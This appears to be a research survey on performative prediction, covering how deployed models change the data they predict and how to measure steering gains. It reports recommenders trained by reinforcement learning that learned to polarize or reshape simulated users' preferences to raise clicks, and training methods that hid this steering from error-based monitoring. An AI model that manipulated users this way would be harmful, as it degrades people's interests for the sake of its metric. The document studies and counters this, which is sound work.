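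They propose a two-stage algorithm that first estimates how the model affects the data, then uses the estimate to choose a model. In the location family from earlier, the average outcome was 6 plus 0.4 times the forecast. A company that doesn't know this rule can try forecasts of 5 and 15, observe average outcomes of 8 and 12, and infer that each extra unit of forecast adds 0.4. A forecast of zero would give the uninfluenced average of 6. The company can then calculate that a forecast of 10 would be correct without having deployed it.

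In the full algorithm, the company deploys randomly chosen models and estimates their influence by least squares. It then deploys the zero model repeatedly to collect uninfluenced data, shifts those data by the estimated influence of each candidate model, and picks the candidate with the lowest average loss. If the data have about as many dimensions as the model has parameters, the number of samples needed grows with d/Δ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a model with 100 parameters and a Δ of 0.01 needs 10,000 samples, compared with 100 million for derivative-free search.

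Miller and colleagues tested both methods in a simulation based on credit data, in which loan applicants changed their features to look less risky. When the applicants responded weakly, both methods were more accurate than two forms of gradient descent that ignore the model's influence. The two-stage algorithm needed a few thousand samples, while derivative-free search hadn't fully converged after a million. When the response was a million times as strong, the two-stage algorithm lost only a little accuracy, but derivative-free search failed even after extensive tuning.

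The simulated applicants changed their features but not whether they defaulted, so these results don't show either method making defaults more predictable. The two-stage algorithm, as tested, also assumes that models only shift the data. It would need a richer model of people's responses to detect that some forecasts make outcomes less variable. With such a model, it would steer whenever steering lowered the loss, since it accounts for the effect on people from the start.

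### When selection rewards an earlier sacrifice

Krueger and colleagues designed a small prediction problem to test whether a training method reveals the incentive to steer outcomes. At each step, a model forecasts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no variance at the next step.

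Forecasting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, this forecast reduces the expected squared error at the next step by 1. A model that keeps doing this has a total expected error of about 1.25 per step, compared with 2 for a model that always forecasts zero.

Ordinary gradient descent adjusts the model using only the error at the current step. The extra 0.25 pushes the forecast back toward zero, while the benefit comes later, when it looks as if the data just happened to be easier to predict. In the experiments, models trained this way almost never learned to make the high forecast.

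Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. They ranked the copies by loss at the last step of each interval. If a copy had made a high forecast one step earlier, its last outcome was easier to predict, so it was more likely to be duplicated. With large populations, this training often produced models that made the high forecast, even though the loss function had not changed.

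A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous choice. The table shows the learner's reward.

| Previous choice | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more right away, but a learner that always defects gets −½ per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Like the high forecast in the first test, cooperating is therefore a sacrifice now for better conditions later. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximize only immediate reward, so the learners should have defected. Ordinary training produced defectors, but population-based training often produced cooperators. Larger populations made cooperation more likely because they were more likely to contain an unusually cooperative copy. Shorter intervals between selections also made it more likely,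 because they gave that copy more chances to spread.

Cooperation emerged even when selection took place after every step, which a longer time horizon can't explain. Correlation can explain it, because a copy that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and so tends to have a higher reward.

Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based selection with an outer training loop that maximized total reward over the interval, cooperation appeared only for intervals longer than one step. They also tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner came to cooperate most of the time. It usually repeated its last choice, so its value estimates mostly reflected repeated cooperation, worth 0, and repeated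 defection, worth −½. But these runs started from a cooperative state with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that start, Q-learning always led to defection.

So a training method can favor long-term steering even if nobody designed it to optimize beyond the next step. To prevent this, Krueger and colleagues use context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that when one learner makes a sacrifice, a competitor gets the benefit. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to near-baseline levels in both tests and stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation. The main exception was population-based training with only 10 learners and selection after every step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20 percent of the time.

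### The simulated news site

In a somewhat more realistic test, Krueger and colleagues used their simulated news site, with 10 types each of users and articles. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click, and the site chose the top article by sampling from the network's predictions. Seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic relative to the others. The researchers ran 20 trials with groups of 20 recommenders, with and without population-based selection for accuracy after every 10 steps.

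Selection made accuracy rise faster and the user base change faster. Users' interests also changed faster, and more overall. Above 60 percent accuracy, recommenders under selection had caused more change than equally accurate ones without it, but at low accuracies they had caused less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong predictors can benefit from changing their users.

Users also changed without selection, so the experiment is evidence only that selection can add to the change. The pattern appeared only when the user types started out about equally common and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

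Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shifts here, and without selection it mainly interfered with learning. As the simulated audiences grew apart, a recommender that moved between them needed different predictions for each. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for this setting.

### Does maximizing clicks make people predictable?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that the best way for an algorithm to maximize clicks is to change users' preferences so that they become more predictable. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a blog post about this passage, calls the claim bold and surprising. Russell also writes that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to maximize its reward. Ashton and Franklin (2022) say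 this sentence was the origin of their paper, *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*.

Greater predictability can bring in more clicks. Suppose a user clicks on half the sports stories and half the political stories a site shows her. The site can't get her to click more than half the time. If she instead always clicked on politics and never on sports, she would be perfectly predictable, and the site could get a click every time by showing her politics. But more predictable users bring in more clicks only if they strongly like something the site can offer, since people who never click are predictable too.

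Whether an algorithm would learn to change users this way depends on its training. An algorithm that predicts the next click and shows the item most likely to get it is not rewarded for making later clicks more likely. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize total reward over many steps, can reward it for that.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested this with simulated users who each received 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. They assumed that content from the opposing side strengthens a user's leaning, because research suggests that such exposure can increase polarization. For example, showing right-wing articles to a left-wing user made her more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a maximum of 75 percent.

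A recommender trained with Q-learning, this time counting future clicks, exploited the effect. For left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to learn their preferences. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, though these users rarely clicked on them, and in the second half it switched to left-wing articles. It did the reverse for right-wing users and used the same strategy on partisan users it had never seen in training. Centrist users were the exception, because its recommendations couldn't polarize them.

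The extra clicks may have added little, since a simple recommender that chose sources at random for the first third and then stuck with the most-clicked one earned similar rewards. The Q-learning recommender still learned the polarizing strategy in every retraining.

Raising the click rate also didn't always make clicks easier to predict. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article. If that rose to the maximum of 75 percent, the expected squared loss of a correct forecast would fall from 0.24 to about 0.19. But if a moderate user's chance rose from 30 to 60 percent, the loss would rise from 0.21 to 0.24.

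### Users who choose less randomly

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) built predictability into its simulation more directly. Each user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and the closer an item is to that direction, the more likely the user is to choose it. Users whose preferences lie in some regions of the circle choose less randomly than others. Suppose a user chooses between two equally common items, one that matches her preferences exactly and one at a right angle to them. She picks the matching item 73 percent of the time if her preferences are in one of two special regions, and 98 percent of the time if they are in the other.

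Users could also shift their preferences toward what they expected to enjoy more, given what the site was likely to show them. A recommender could therefore increase engagement by moving users toward preferences that made their choices more consistent. Carroll and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a myopic recommender that maximized only immediate engagement.

Reinforcement learning concentrated users in one region and achieved an average total engagement of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for the myopic recommender. But the items users chose under reinforcement learning scored −0.08 by their initial preferences, compared with 1.99 under the myopic recommender. The myopic recommender pushed users toward the same region, but less strongly. Users given random recommendations drifted the other way.

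Carroll and colleagues also trained a recommender whose objective gave weight to users' initial preferences and to the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. Its engagement was lower, at 5.28, but the items it chose had a value of 6.21 when judged by users' initial preferences. Estimating both kinds of preferences from real data would require a model of how people respond to recommendations, like the first stage of Miller and colleagues' algorithm. Carroll and colleagues trained such a model on the simulated users' past choices, and a recommender trained with it still avoided most of the unwanted shifts.

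They acknowledge that they chose the setup so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change preferences, and that real settings may differ. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their simulation as highly simplified and suggest repeating it with the deep reinforcement learning methods that large platforms use. Companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on recommenders that use these methods, and Carroll and colleagues report that this work has improved performance significantly. They also noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

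Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, an algorithm exploits its influence on users only if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. Researchers can simulate that world, but for a real platform they would have to estimate what the training would have produced there. Showing that users' preferences changed after the platform adopted reinforcement learning wouldn't be enough to establish exploitation.

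## How can a gain be divided between better prediction and more predictable outcomes?

Suppose a company replaces its model and the prediction loss falls. The new model may fit people better, or people may have become easier to predict, and the fall alone doesn't show which. To separate the two, the company needs to know how each model performs on data collected while the other is in use.

### Learning and steering

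Let φ be the model the company used before and θ the new one. Hardt and colleagues write the performative risk of the new model as

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))],

where Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the expected loss of θ on data produced by deploying φ. The company can lower this term by learning from the data it already has. The bracket is the steering term, which is the change in θ's loss when its own deployment changes the data. Hardt and colleagues call the identity a tautology, since it adds a quantity and subtracts it again. It therefore holds for any two models.

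In the biased coin example with ε = 0.25, suppose the company moves from the supervised model (φ = 0.1) to the optimum (θ = 0.2). The table shows the loss of each model on each set of data. The percentages are for people with x = +1.

| | Old data (true probability 62.5%) | New data (true probability 65%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (forecast 60%) | 0.235 | 0.230 |
| New model (forecast 70%) | 0.240 | 0.230 |

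The company's loss falls from 0.235 to 0.230. On the old data, the new model's loss is 0.005 higher than the old model's. By the identity, learning therefore contributes +0.005 to the change in loss and steering contributes −0.010.

But we could also change the data first and the model afterwards. The new data lower the old model's loss from 0.235 to 0.230. Switching to the new model then makes no difference, because the two models' predictions, 60 and 70 percent, are equally far from the new data's rate of 65 percent. In this order, steering contributes −0.005 and learning contributes nothing.

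We can also compare the two parts of the loss before and after, as in earlier sections. The irreducible uncertainty falls by 0.0069, and the forecast error rises by 0.0019.

| Accounting | Better prediction | Changed data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model first | +0.0050 | −0.0100 | −0.0050 |
| Change the data first | 0 | −0.0050 | −0.0050 |
| Forecast error and uncertainty | +0.0019 | −0.0069 | −0.0050 |

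The size of the steering gain depends on the accounting method, so the method should suit what we want to find out. Changing the model first shows how far the loss after launch differs from what a test on old data would have predicted. Here the test would have predicted 0.240, and the actual loss was 0.230. Changing the data first shows how much easier the new data are for the old model to predict. It also shows whether the new model is better than the old one at predicting people as they are now, which here it isn't. Going back to the old model would still raise the loss to 0.235, because the true probability would return to 62.5 percent. Splitting the loss into error and uncertainty shows whether outcomes have become easier to predict for someone who already knows the true probabilities.

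In the coin example, all three methods attribute the whole fall to changed data. In other cases they disagree even about whether the changed data raised or lowered the loss. In the location family from earlier, the average outcome is 6 plus 0.4 times the forecast. If the company raises its forecast from 6 to 10, the average outcome rises from 8.4 to 10 and the squared loss falls by 5.76. Changing the model first gives −3.20 for learning and −2.56 for steering. Changing the data first gives +10.24 for steering, because the outcomes move away from the old forecast, and −16 for learning. The uncertainty doesn't change. A negative steering term in the identity therefore doesn't prove that outcomes have become more predictable, since they may only have moved closer to the new forecast.

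### Who changed, and how

The change in the data can have several causes. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) holds the model fixed and splits the change in its loss into three parts, which come from changes in people's baseline characteristics, in their other features given those characteristics, and in their outcomes given both. A company could use such a split to separate the effect of losing some users from the effect of changing the behavior of those who stay.

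The split again depends on which change we count first. In the earlier example of a service with 100 users, 10 of the 20 hard-to-predict users left. Suppose the other 10 also change their behavior, so that their loss falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and the average across all users falls from 0.160 to 0.122. If we count the departures first, they account for 0.027 of the fall and the changed behavior accounts for 0.011. If we count the changed behavior first, it accounts for 0.020 and the departures account for 0.018.

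*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by averaging each change's contribution over all possible orders, using the Shapley value from game theory. In the example, the departures then account for 0.022 and behavior for 0.016. This method gives a single answer, but it is a convention for dividing the total and doesn't show which change came first.

The method also requires knowing which variables cause which. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model's loss changes by the same amount whether a feature causes the outcome or the outcome causes the feature. The correct attribution differs between the two cases, and the data alone generally can't show which direction is right. The method also fails if the new data contain kinds of people who were absent from the old data, because the old data then contain nobody like them to reweight.

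### Measuring the four losses

To fill in the table of four losses, a company can save its old data and, after launching the new model, keep recording the old model's forecasts without showing them to anyone. It can then score both models on both sets of data. But the two sets come from different periods, so if a holiday after the launch made everyone's habits more regular, the company would count that effect as steering.

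The company can solve this problem by giving each model to a random half of its users at the same time, then scoring both models on both halves. In the coin example, the losses would be 0.235 and 0.240 on the half with the old forecasts, and 0.230 for both models on the other half. An ordinary A/B test scores each model only on its own half, so it measures the total gain but can't divide it.

Even with all four losses, the company doesn't know the irreducible uncertainty. For the coin, it can estimate this by counting how often the event happens to each type of person. With hundreds of features, few people share the same profile, so the company has to train the best model it can on each half and use its loss as the estimate. That model's expected loss on fresh data can't be lower than the true uncertainty, but it may be higher. If the loss is lower in one half than in the other, the outcomes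 there may be more certain, or the patterns may be easier to learn.

These comparisons measure steering relative to the old model, which may already have changed people if it has been in use for years. To measure the whole effect, the company can withhold predictions from a random group while still recording what the model would have predicted. In the coin example, the event happens to 60 percent of people with x = +1 who receive no forecast, compared with 65 percent under the optimal model.

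Withholding forecasts works best when people can go without them. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) point out in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* that predictors are often built so deeply into large software systems that it isn't clear what should happen when one is turned off. A news site that turns off its predictor still has to put some story at the top of the page, and whatever rule it uses to choose one will also affect readers. Withholding forecasts also can't undo the effects of earlier forecasts on the same people.

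### Adding noise to the forecasts

Wager and colleagues propose a method that works while the predictor is running. In their example, a search engine predicts which results are "newsy" partly from how often people click on them. When the engine features a result it predicts is newsy, the result gets more clicks, which raises the next prediction. To detect such loops, the engine adds a small random number to each forecast before using it. This number is unrelated to anything else, so it can correlate with the next forecast only if the current forecast affected something the model later observed.

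If raising today's forecast by one unit raises tomorrow's by β, the company can estimate β by regressing tomorrow's forecasts on the random numbers. The standard error is roughly

(standard deviation of tomorrow's forecasts) / (standard deviation of the noise × √n),

where n is the number of forecasts. Suppose tomorrow's forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points, the noise has one of 1 point, and n is 10,000. The standard error is then 0.1. If today's forecasts predict tomorrow's to within about 2 points, taking them into account reduces the standard error to 0.02.

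The same design can measure the effect on outcomes. In the coin example, each person's probability moves with her own forecast, so regressing outcomes on the noise would recover ε = 0.25. But a single yes-or-no outcome varies a lot by chance, so a precise estimate takes many forecasts. With a noise of 1 point, the company would need about 900,000 forecasts for a standard error of 0.05. With 5 points, it would need about 37,000, but the noise would raise its average squared loss by about 0.0013. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes the same trade-off, in which adding more noise gives a better measurement of feedback but makes the published predictions worse.

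Adding a small amount of noise to forecasts shows only the effects of forecasts close to the current ones. Wager and colleagues combine these local effects into a single curve by assuming that feedback adds to whatever the next forecast would have been without it. The method wouldn't detect a jump at a cutoff that the noisy forecasts never cross. An effect on outcomes also doesn't imply a steering gain, since raising an event's probability from 40 to 50 percent makes the outcome harder to predict.

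### Baselines and groups of people

An easier check is to track both the model's loss and the loss of a simple baseline forecast. If both fall by the same amount, the data have probably become easier to predict. The result depends on the baseline, however. In the coin example, a constant forecast of 50 percent has a loss of 0.25 before and after the change, even though the outcomes have become more certain. The loss of a baseline that forecasts the current average for each type falls from 0.2344 to 0.2275, which is the whole fall in uncertainty. A baseline without the relevant features therefore can't detect steering that drives groups apart. And since any baseline's loss can fall for reasons unrelated to the model, the company still needs a randomized comparison to find the cause.

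Randomizing individuals fails when people affect one another. Suppose a navigation app gives a traffic forecast to half of the drivers in a city. Some of them avoid a busy road, so traffic on it moves faster for everyone. Drivers with and without the forecast then have similar travel times on that road, so comparing them would suggest that the forecast had almost no effect on traffic. Randomly choosing which cities get the forecast would reveal the effect, if few people drive between them.

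Randomizing whole groups instead of individuals reduces the amount of information, because people in the same place tend to have similar outcomes. If a trial has 100 clinics with 200 patients each, and outcomes within a clinic have a correlation of 0.05, the standard formula divides the 20,000 patients by 1 + 199 × 0.05, so they provide about as much information as 1,800 independent patients. A company may not have enough separate groups to detect a small gain.

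### Detecting drift in a stream of cases

In systems that continuously receive new cases, such as loan applications or card payments, the mix of cases changes for many reasons. The operator may want to know whether the model's own predictions are one of them. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) call changes caused by the model's predictions "performative drift" and propose a method for detecting them.

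The method temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an artificial pattern, predicting 1 for every case in some ranges of a feature and 0 for every case in the others. After a fixed number of cases, usually 1,000 in the experiments, it swaps the two labels. It then compares how the mix of cases changed while a class received correct predictions with how it changed while the predictions were wrong. If approving a certain kind of applicant leads similar people to apply, such applicants should become more common only while the pattern approves them.

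In simulations with strong feedback, the method usually detected performative drift. It also coped with unrelated changes unless they came more often than the labels swapped. When there was no performative drift, it raised a false alarm in 0 to 20 percent of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but their statistical test had a threshold of 1 percent, so an operator couldn't treat that threshold as the actual false alarm rate.

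A standard detector that raises an alarm when a model's errors increase missed the performative drift in every scenario tested, because the feedback didn't raise the error rate and could even lower it. A company that monitors only for rising errors would miss steering for the same reason. Another standard detector, which looks for changes in the data, reliably found drift caused by a model unless the effect was very weak. But it doesn't show whether the model or something else caused the change.

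The new method requires deliberately wrong predictions, which could mean rejecting good loan applicants. It also works poorly once the model has pushed the data to a stable state, because the mix of cases no longer changes. It never detected the drift in a credit card dataset where only 0.172 percent of cases belonged to one class. Gower-Winter and colleagues found no real dataset with known performative drift, so they added artificial feedback to existing data. A correct alarm shows only that predictions are changing which cases arrive, so the company would still have to measure whether this lowers its loss.

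### When the test group responds differently

Companies often try a new model on a small group before releasing it to everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what can go wrong when both the test group and the wider population respond to the predictions. In the worst case it identifies, the test group makes the predictions come true and the wider population makes them fail. For example, drivers in a San Francisco trial might act as an app forecasts while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the opposite.

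Suppose that in the coin example ε is 0.25 in the test group but −0.25 in the population. A forecast of 70 percent then leads to a true probability of 65 percent in the test group, with a loss of 0.230, and 55 percent in the population, with a loss of 0.270. The company would have mistaken a steering gain in the test group for evidence that the model would do well elsewhere.

Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how large such gaps can be. These limits grow with the share of people in the test group whose data change after deployment, so the more a model changes the people it learns from, the weaker the guarantee for everyone else. Retraining on the changed group also weakens it, but observing several rounds of changes gives a better estimate of how many people in the population will respond.

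Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with German records of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them, or about 3 percent, had at least one change in their data. With 95 percent confidence, the model's log loss on the population would exceed its loss on the changed sample by at most about 0.3. Almost all of this margin, 0.29, came from the changed data. The guarantee is loose, because forecasting 50 percent for everyone has a log loss of only 0.69. The records also didn't include any predictions that job centers had actually used, so the researchers don't present the calculation as a measurement of how job seekers respond.

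### Separating the goals

A company that knew how each person's outcome depended on the forecast she received could calculate every loss in the table without deploying the new model. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, study a setting where this is possible in principle. A person with features x receives a forecast or decision f, and the event then happens with probability p(x, f). Forecasts can change people's outcomes but not their features or who is in the population.

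Kim and Perdomo use "forecasting" and "steering" for different goals with separate losses, such as squared loss for accuracy and 1 − y for making the event happen. Hardt and colleagues instead divide a single loss into two parts.

For the coin with ε = 0.25, the probability for people with x = +1 is 0.6 + 0.25(f − 0.5). The company can use this formula to calculate that a forecast of 63.3 percent would be correct, 70 percent would minimize the squared loss, and 100 percent would make the event most likely, at 72.5 percent. It can therefore see how each goal would affect people before choosing one.

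The true p may be far too complicated to learn. Kim and Perdomo choose a set of losses and a set of decision rules, and prove that a simpler model can still lead to decisions nearly as good as the best rule's for every loss in the set. They call this model a performative omnipredictor. The company can learn one from data in which it assigned forecasts at random, without deploying each candidate rule. The guarantee covers only the chosen losses and rules, so the model may still give some people the wrong probability. Assigning forecasts at random may also be unacceptable when they determine who gets a loan or medical treatment.

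### Accurate models that harm patients

Dividing a gain correctly doesn't show whether the people involved are better off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. To avoid overtreatment, the clinic decides to treat only the patients who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors usually die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumors respond to it better than slow-growing ones.

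Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumors and a 70 percent chance of surviving six months, with or without treatment. The other half have fast-growing tumors and a 50 percent chance with treatment but 30 percent without it. The clinic used to treat everyone, so the model correctly forecasts 70 percent for the first group and 50 percent for the second.

| | Before deployment | After deployment | After retraining |
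|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumors | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumors | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Irreducible uncertainty | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Forecast error | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Squared loss | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Deploying the model leaves the squared loss unchanged, and retraining then lowers it, even though average survival has fallen from 60 to 50 percent. The AUC, a common measure in medicine, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.70 as soon as the clinic deploys the model, because survival rates in the two groups now differ more.

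Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC can't fall if the clinic treats only patients predicted to do well and treatment harms no kind of patient. Their proof assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that the clinic previously treated either everyone or no one. In their simulations, harmful models sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when treatment effects weren't unusually large.

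A model's AUC can fall because the model is helping patients. If doctors use it to find patients at high risk of a heart attack and treat them effectively, those patients' risk moves closer to everyone else's. The model then becomes worse at distinguishing patients who will have a heart attack from those who won't. A hospital that judged the model only by its AUC might withdraw it even though it was saving lives.

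Calibration doesn't solve the problem either. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment can't have changed anyone's chances, since the same forecasts match the outcome rates in both periods. Such a model is harmless but useless for choosing treatments. In the radiotherapy example, poor calibration right after deployment would show that something had changed, but retraining would remove this warning while the clinic continued to withhold the treatment.

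To find out whether a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers can use it and comparing how the two groups' patients do. This measures the effect on patients directly, even if the model's accuracy changes. The trial would ideally take place before the clinic adopts the model, because differences in outcomes observed afterwards can also reflect other changes in care.

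Zezulka and Genin (2025) argue in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* that the clinic in such cases is asking for the wrong prediction. They discuss a real model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of dying. The forecasts were accurate because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, and sending them home because of the forecasts could have been disastrous. The resulting deaths would have shown that the forecasts were wrong, but when a forecast of a bad outcome leads people to withhold help, the outcome seems to confirm the forecast.

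They recommend forecasting what would happen under each available decision. For the radiotherapy patients, the forecasts would be 50 percent with treatment and 30 percent without it for fast-growing tumors, and 70 percent either way for slow-growing ones. The clinic could then see which patients the treatment helps. Learning these forecasts requires a randomized trial or records that include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

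## How large are steering gains compared with accuracy gains?

A company can work out how much of a gain came from changed data if it can score its old and new models on both the old and new data. Outsiders such as regulators can rarely do this, but they may be able to measure how much the company can change people's behavior, which limits how much it could gain by steering them.

### Performative power

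Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power, P, as the largest average change in people's data that it can cause by its choice of model:

P is the largest average distance between a person's current data and her data under f, over all models f the firm could deploy.

The investigator decides whose data to count, how to measure distance, and which models the firm could plausibly deploy. For a video site, the data might be the hours each viewer spends on one genre. Changes in opposite directions don't cancel. If a new model made half the viewers watch an hour more and the other half an hour less, average viewing time would stay the same, but P would be at least one hour.

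P is a causal effect, so measuring it doesn't require a model of the market or knowledge of the firm's goals.

### A ceiling on the gain

Let L be the most that any model's loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Hardt and colleagues prove that if a model is trained by ordinary supervised learning on data from any earlier deployment, its performative risk is at most 4LP above the lowest possible.

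The proof compares the supervised model with the performative optimum, first on the old data and then on the data each produces. No available model moves the data more than P from where they are now, so any two models produce data at most 2P apart, and switching between these datasets changes a model's loss by at most 2LP. On the old data, the supervised model's loss is no higher than the optimum's. Deployment raises the supervised model's loss by at most 2LP and lowers the optimum's by at most 2LP, so the optimum's loss after deployment is at most 4LP lower than the supervised model's. If the old data come from the model in use now, each move is at most P, and the limit is 2LP.

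Suppose no available model would change the clicks of more than one visitor in 1,000, so P = 0.001. For squared loss and forecasts between 0 and 1, L is 1. Accounting for the model's influence could lower the loss by at most 0.004 compared with supervised learning. That reduction is small for an event with a loss of 0.23, but it would be about a fifth of the loss from forecasting a click that has a 2 percent chance.

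When power is large, the ceiling may be too high to be useful. In the coin example with ε = 0.25, suppose the company currently uses θ = 0.1 and can choose any θ from 0 to 1. Moving to θ = 1 would raise the true probability for people with x = +1 from 62.5 to 85 percent and lower it by the same amount for the others. If nobody's outcome moves the opposite way, P = 0.225. At θ = 1, changing an outcome from 0 to 1 can change the loss by 2, so L = 2 and the ceiling is 4 × 2 × 0.225 = 1.8.

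Supervised learning on the current data gives θ = 0.125, with a performative risk of 0.2328. The optimum has a risk of 0.2300, so the true gap is 0.0028. The model in use now, θ = 0.1, is 0.0050 above the optimum. The limit on the gap is loose partly because it allows values of θ above ½, which correspond to impossible forecasts of more than 100 percent. Excluding them lowers P to 0.1 and L to 1. Even then, the tighter limit of 2LP is 0.2, about 70 times the true gap.

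The ceiling is so loose because it assumes that the data move as far as they can and that all of this movement lowers the loss as fast as possible. In the earlier location family, the average outcome is 6 plus 0.4 times the forecast. A company that forecasts 10 and could choose any forecast from 0 to 20 can move everyone's outcome by up to 4 units, but doing so wouldn't lower its loss because 10 is already the optimal forecast. High power is therefore necessary for a large steering gain, but not sufficient.

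### When the gain comes from sorting people correctly

A firm can also benefit from anticipating people's reactions without making any outcome more certain. Hardt and colleagues study this in strategic classification, a model in which people change their features, at a cost, to get a favorable decision.

Suppose applicants with a credit score above 600 are more likely than not to repay a loan. Anyone can raise her score by up to 50 points before the effort outweighs the loan's value to her, but this doesn't make her more likely to repay. If the lender sets the cutoff at 600, applicants with original scores as low as 550 get loans. A cutoff of 650 admits exactly those who started at 600 or above. Raising the cutoff reduces the lender's error because the lender sorts applicants correctly again, but it doesn't make anyone's repayment easier to predict from her original score.

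This improvement leaves the applicants worse off. Someone who started at 610 used to get the loan without effort and now has to raise her score by 40 points. For someone who started at exactly 600, the effort cancels out the entire value of the loan.

### Competition

Hardt and colleagues first study competition in a "mixture economy", where C firms have the same loss and each person picks one at random. When one firm changes its model, only its own customers respond, so its power is at most 1/C of a monopoly's.

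For the coin with ε = 0.25, the table shows the firms' forecasts for people with x = +1 when no firm can lower its loss by changing its own model.

| Number of firms | Forecast | True probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 65.0% | 0.2300 |
| 2 | 66.0% | 64.0% | 0.2308 |
| 10 | 63.8% | 63.4% | 0.2319 |
| Very many | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |

A firm that exaggerates its forecast incurs all of the resulting forecast error, but its exaggeration moves the outcomes less as the number of firms grows. The forecasts therefore approach the stable point. If the firms colluded, they would all choose the monopoly forecast of 70 percent.

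This result depends on scoring each firm on the whole population. If each firm were scored only on its own customers, who respond only to its forecasts, it would have as much influence over the data it is scored on as a monopoly has. Dividing the market would then leave the incentive to steer unchanged.

Competition can also reduce a firm's power by letting people go elsewhere. In another of Hardt and colleagues' models, two lenders offer identical loans, applicants choose whichever has the lower cutoff, and neither lender will use a cutoff that loses money. In equilibrium, both have the same cutoff and just break even. If one raises its cutoff, its applicants go to the other and behave as they did before, and neither will lower its cutoff because it would lose money. Each lender's performative power is therefore zero. Applicants still have to work to reach the shared cutoff, so the market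 as a whole can affect people even when no single firm can change their behavior.

An outside option has a similar effect on a monopoly. If a loan is worth $500 to an applicant but she could get $400 of value elsewhere, she will spend at most $100 to meet the lender's requirements.

### Personalization

Personalization increases a firm's power because a single rule can't push everyone. Suppose three applicants have credit scores of 500, 600 and 700, and each is willing to raise her score by up to 50 points. A cutoff of 650 moves only the second applicant, because the first can't reach it and the third is already above it. No single cutoff can move more than one of them, so the average change is at most about 17 points.

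A lender that sets a separate requirement for each applicant can ask for 550, 650 and 750, which moves all three applicants by 50 points. Hardt and colleagues prove that full personalization always gives the firm as much power as people's willingness to adapt allows. This increases the largest possible steering gain, but the lender benefits only if the changes make its decisions more accurate.

### Estimating power from the order of a page

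A site usually ranks items by a score, so a small change in the scores can swap the top two items for every visitor. Using a method they call discrete display design, Hardt and colleagues show that P is at least as large as the average effect of this swap on consumption of the item that was originally first. The bound assumes that what one visitor sees doesn't affect what another consumes. With this method, an investigator can reuse existing studies of position effects.

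They apply it to a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, which compared ads whose ranking scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for the top position. Appearing first instead of second added 0.0048 clicks per impression, or about one extra click per 208 impressions, so P is at least 0.0048. The average click rate in second position was 0.0233, so clicks increased by 21 percent.

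Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment on Google and Bing without access to either company's algorithm. They built a browser extension that hid each results page for about 40 milliseconds while it randomly chose whether and how to rearrange the page. A participant who repeated a search got the same arrangement. The 85 participants, recruited personally or by email, used the extension for their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024. The researchers excluded each person's first four days and some pages that the extension couldn't reliably rearrange, which left 45,625 clicks, almost 99 percent of them on Google.

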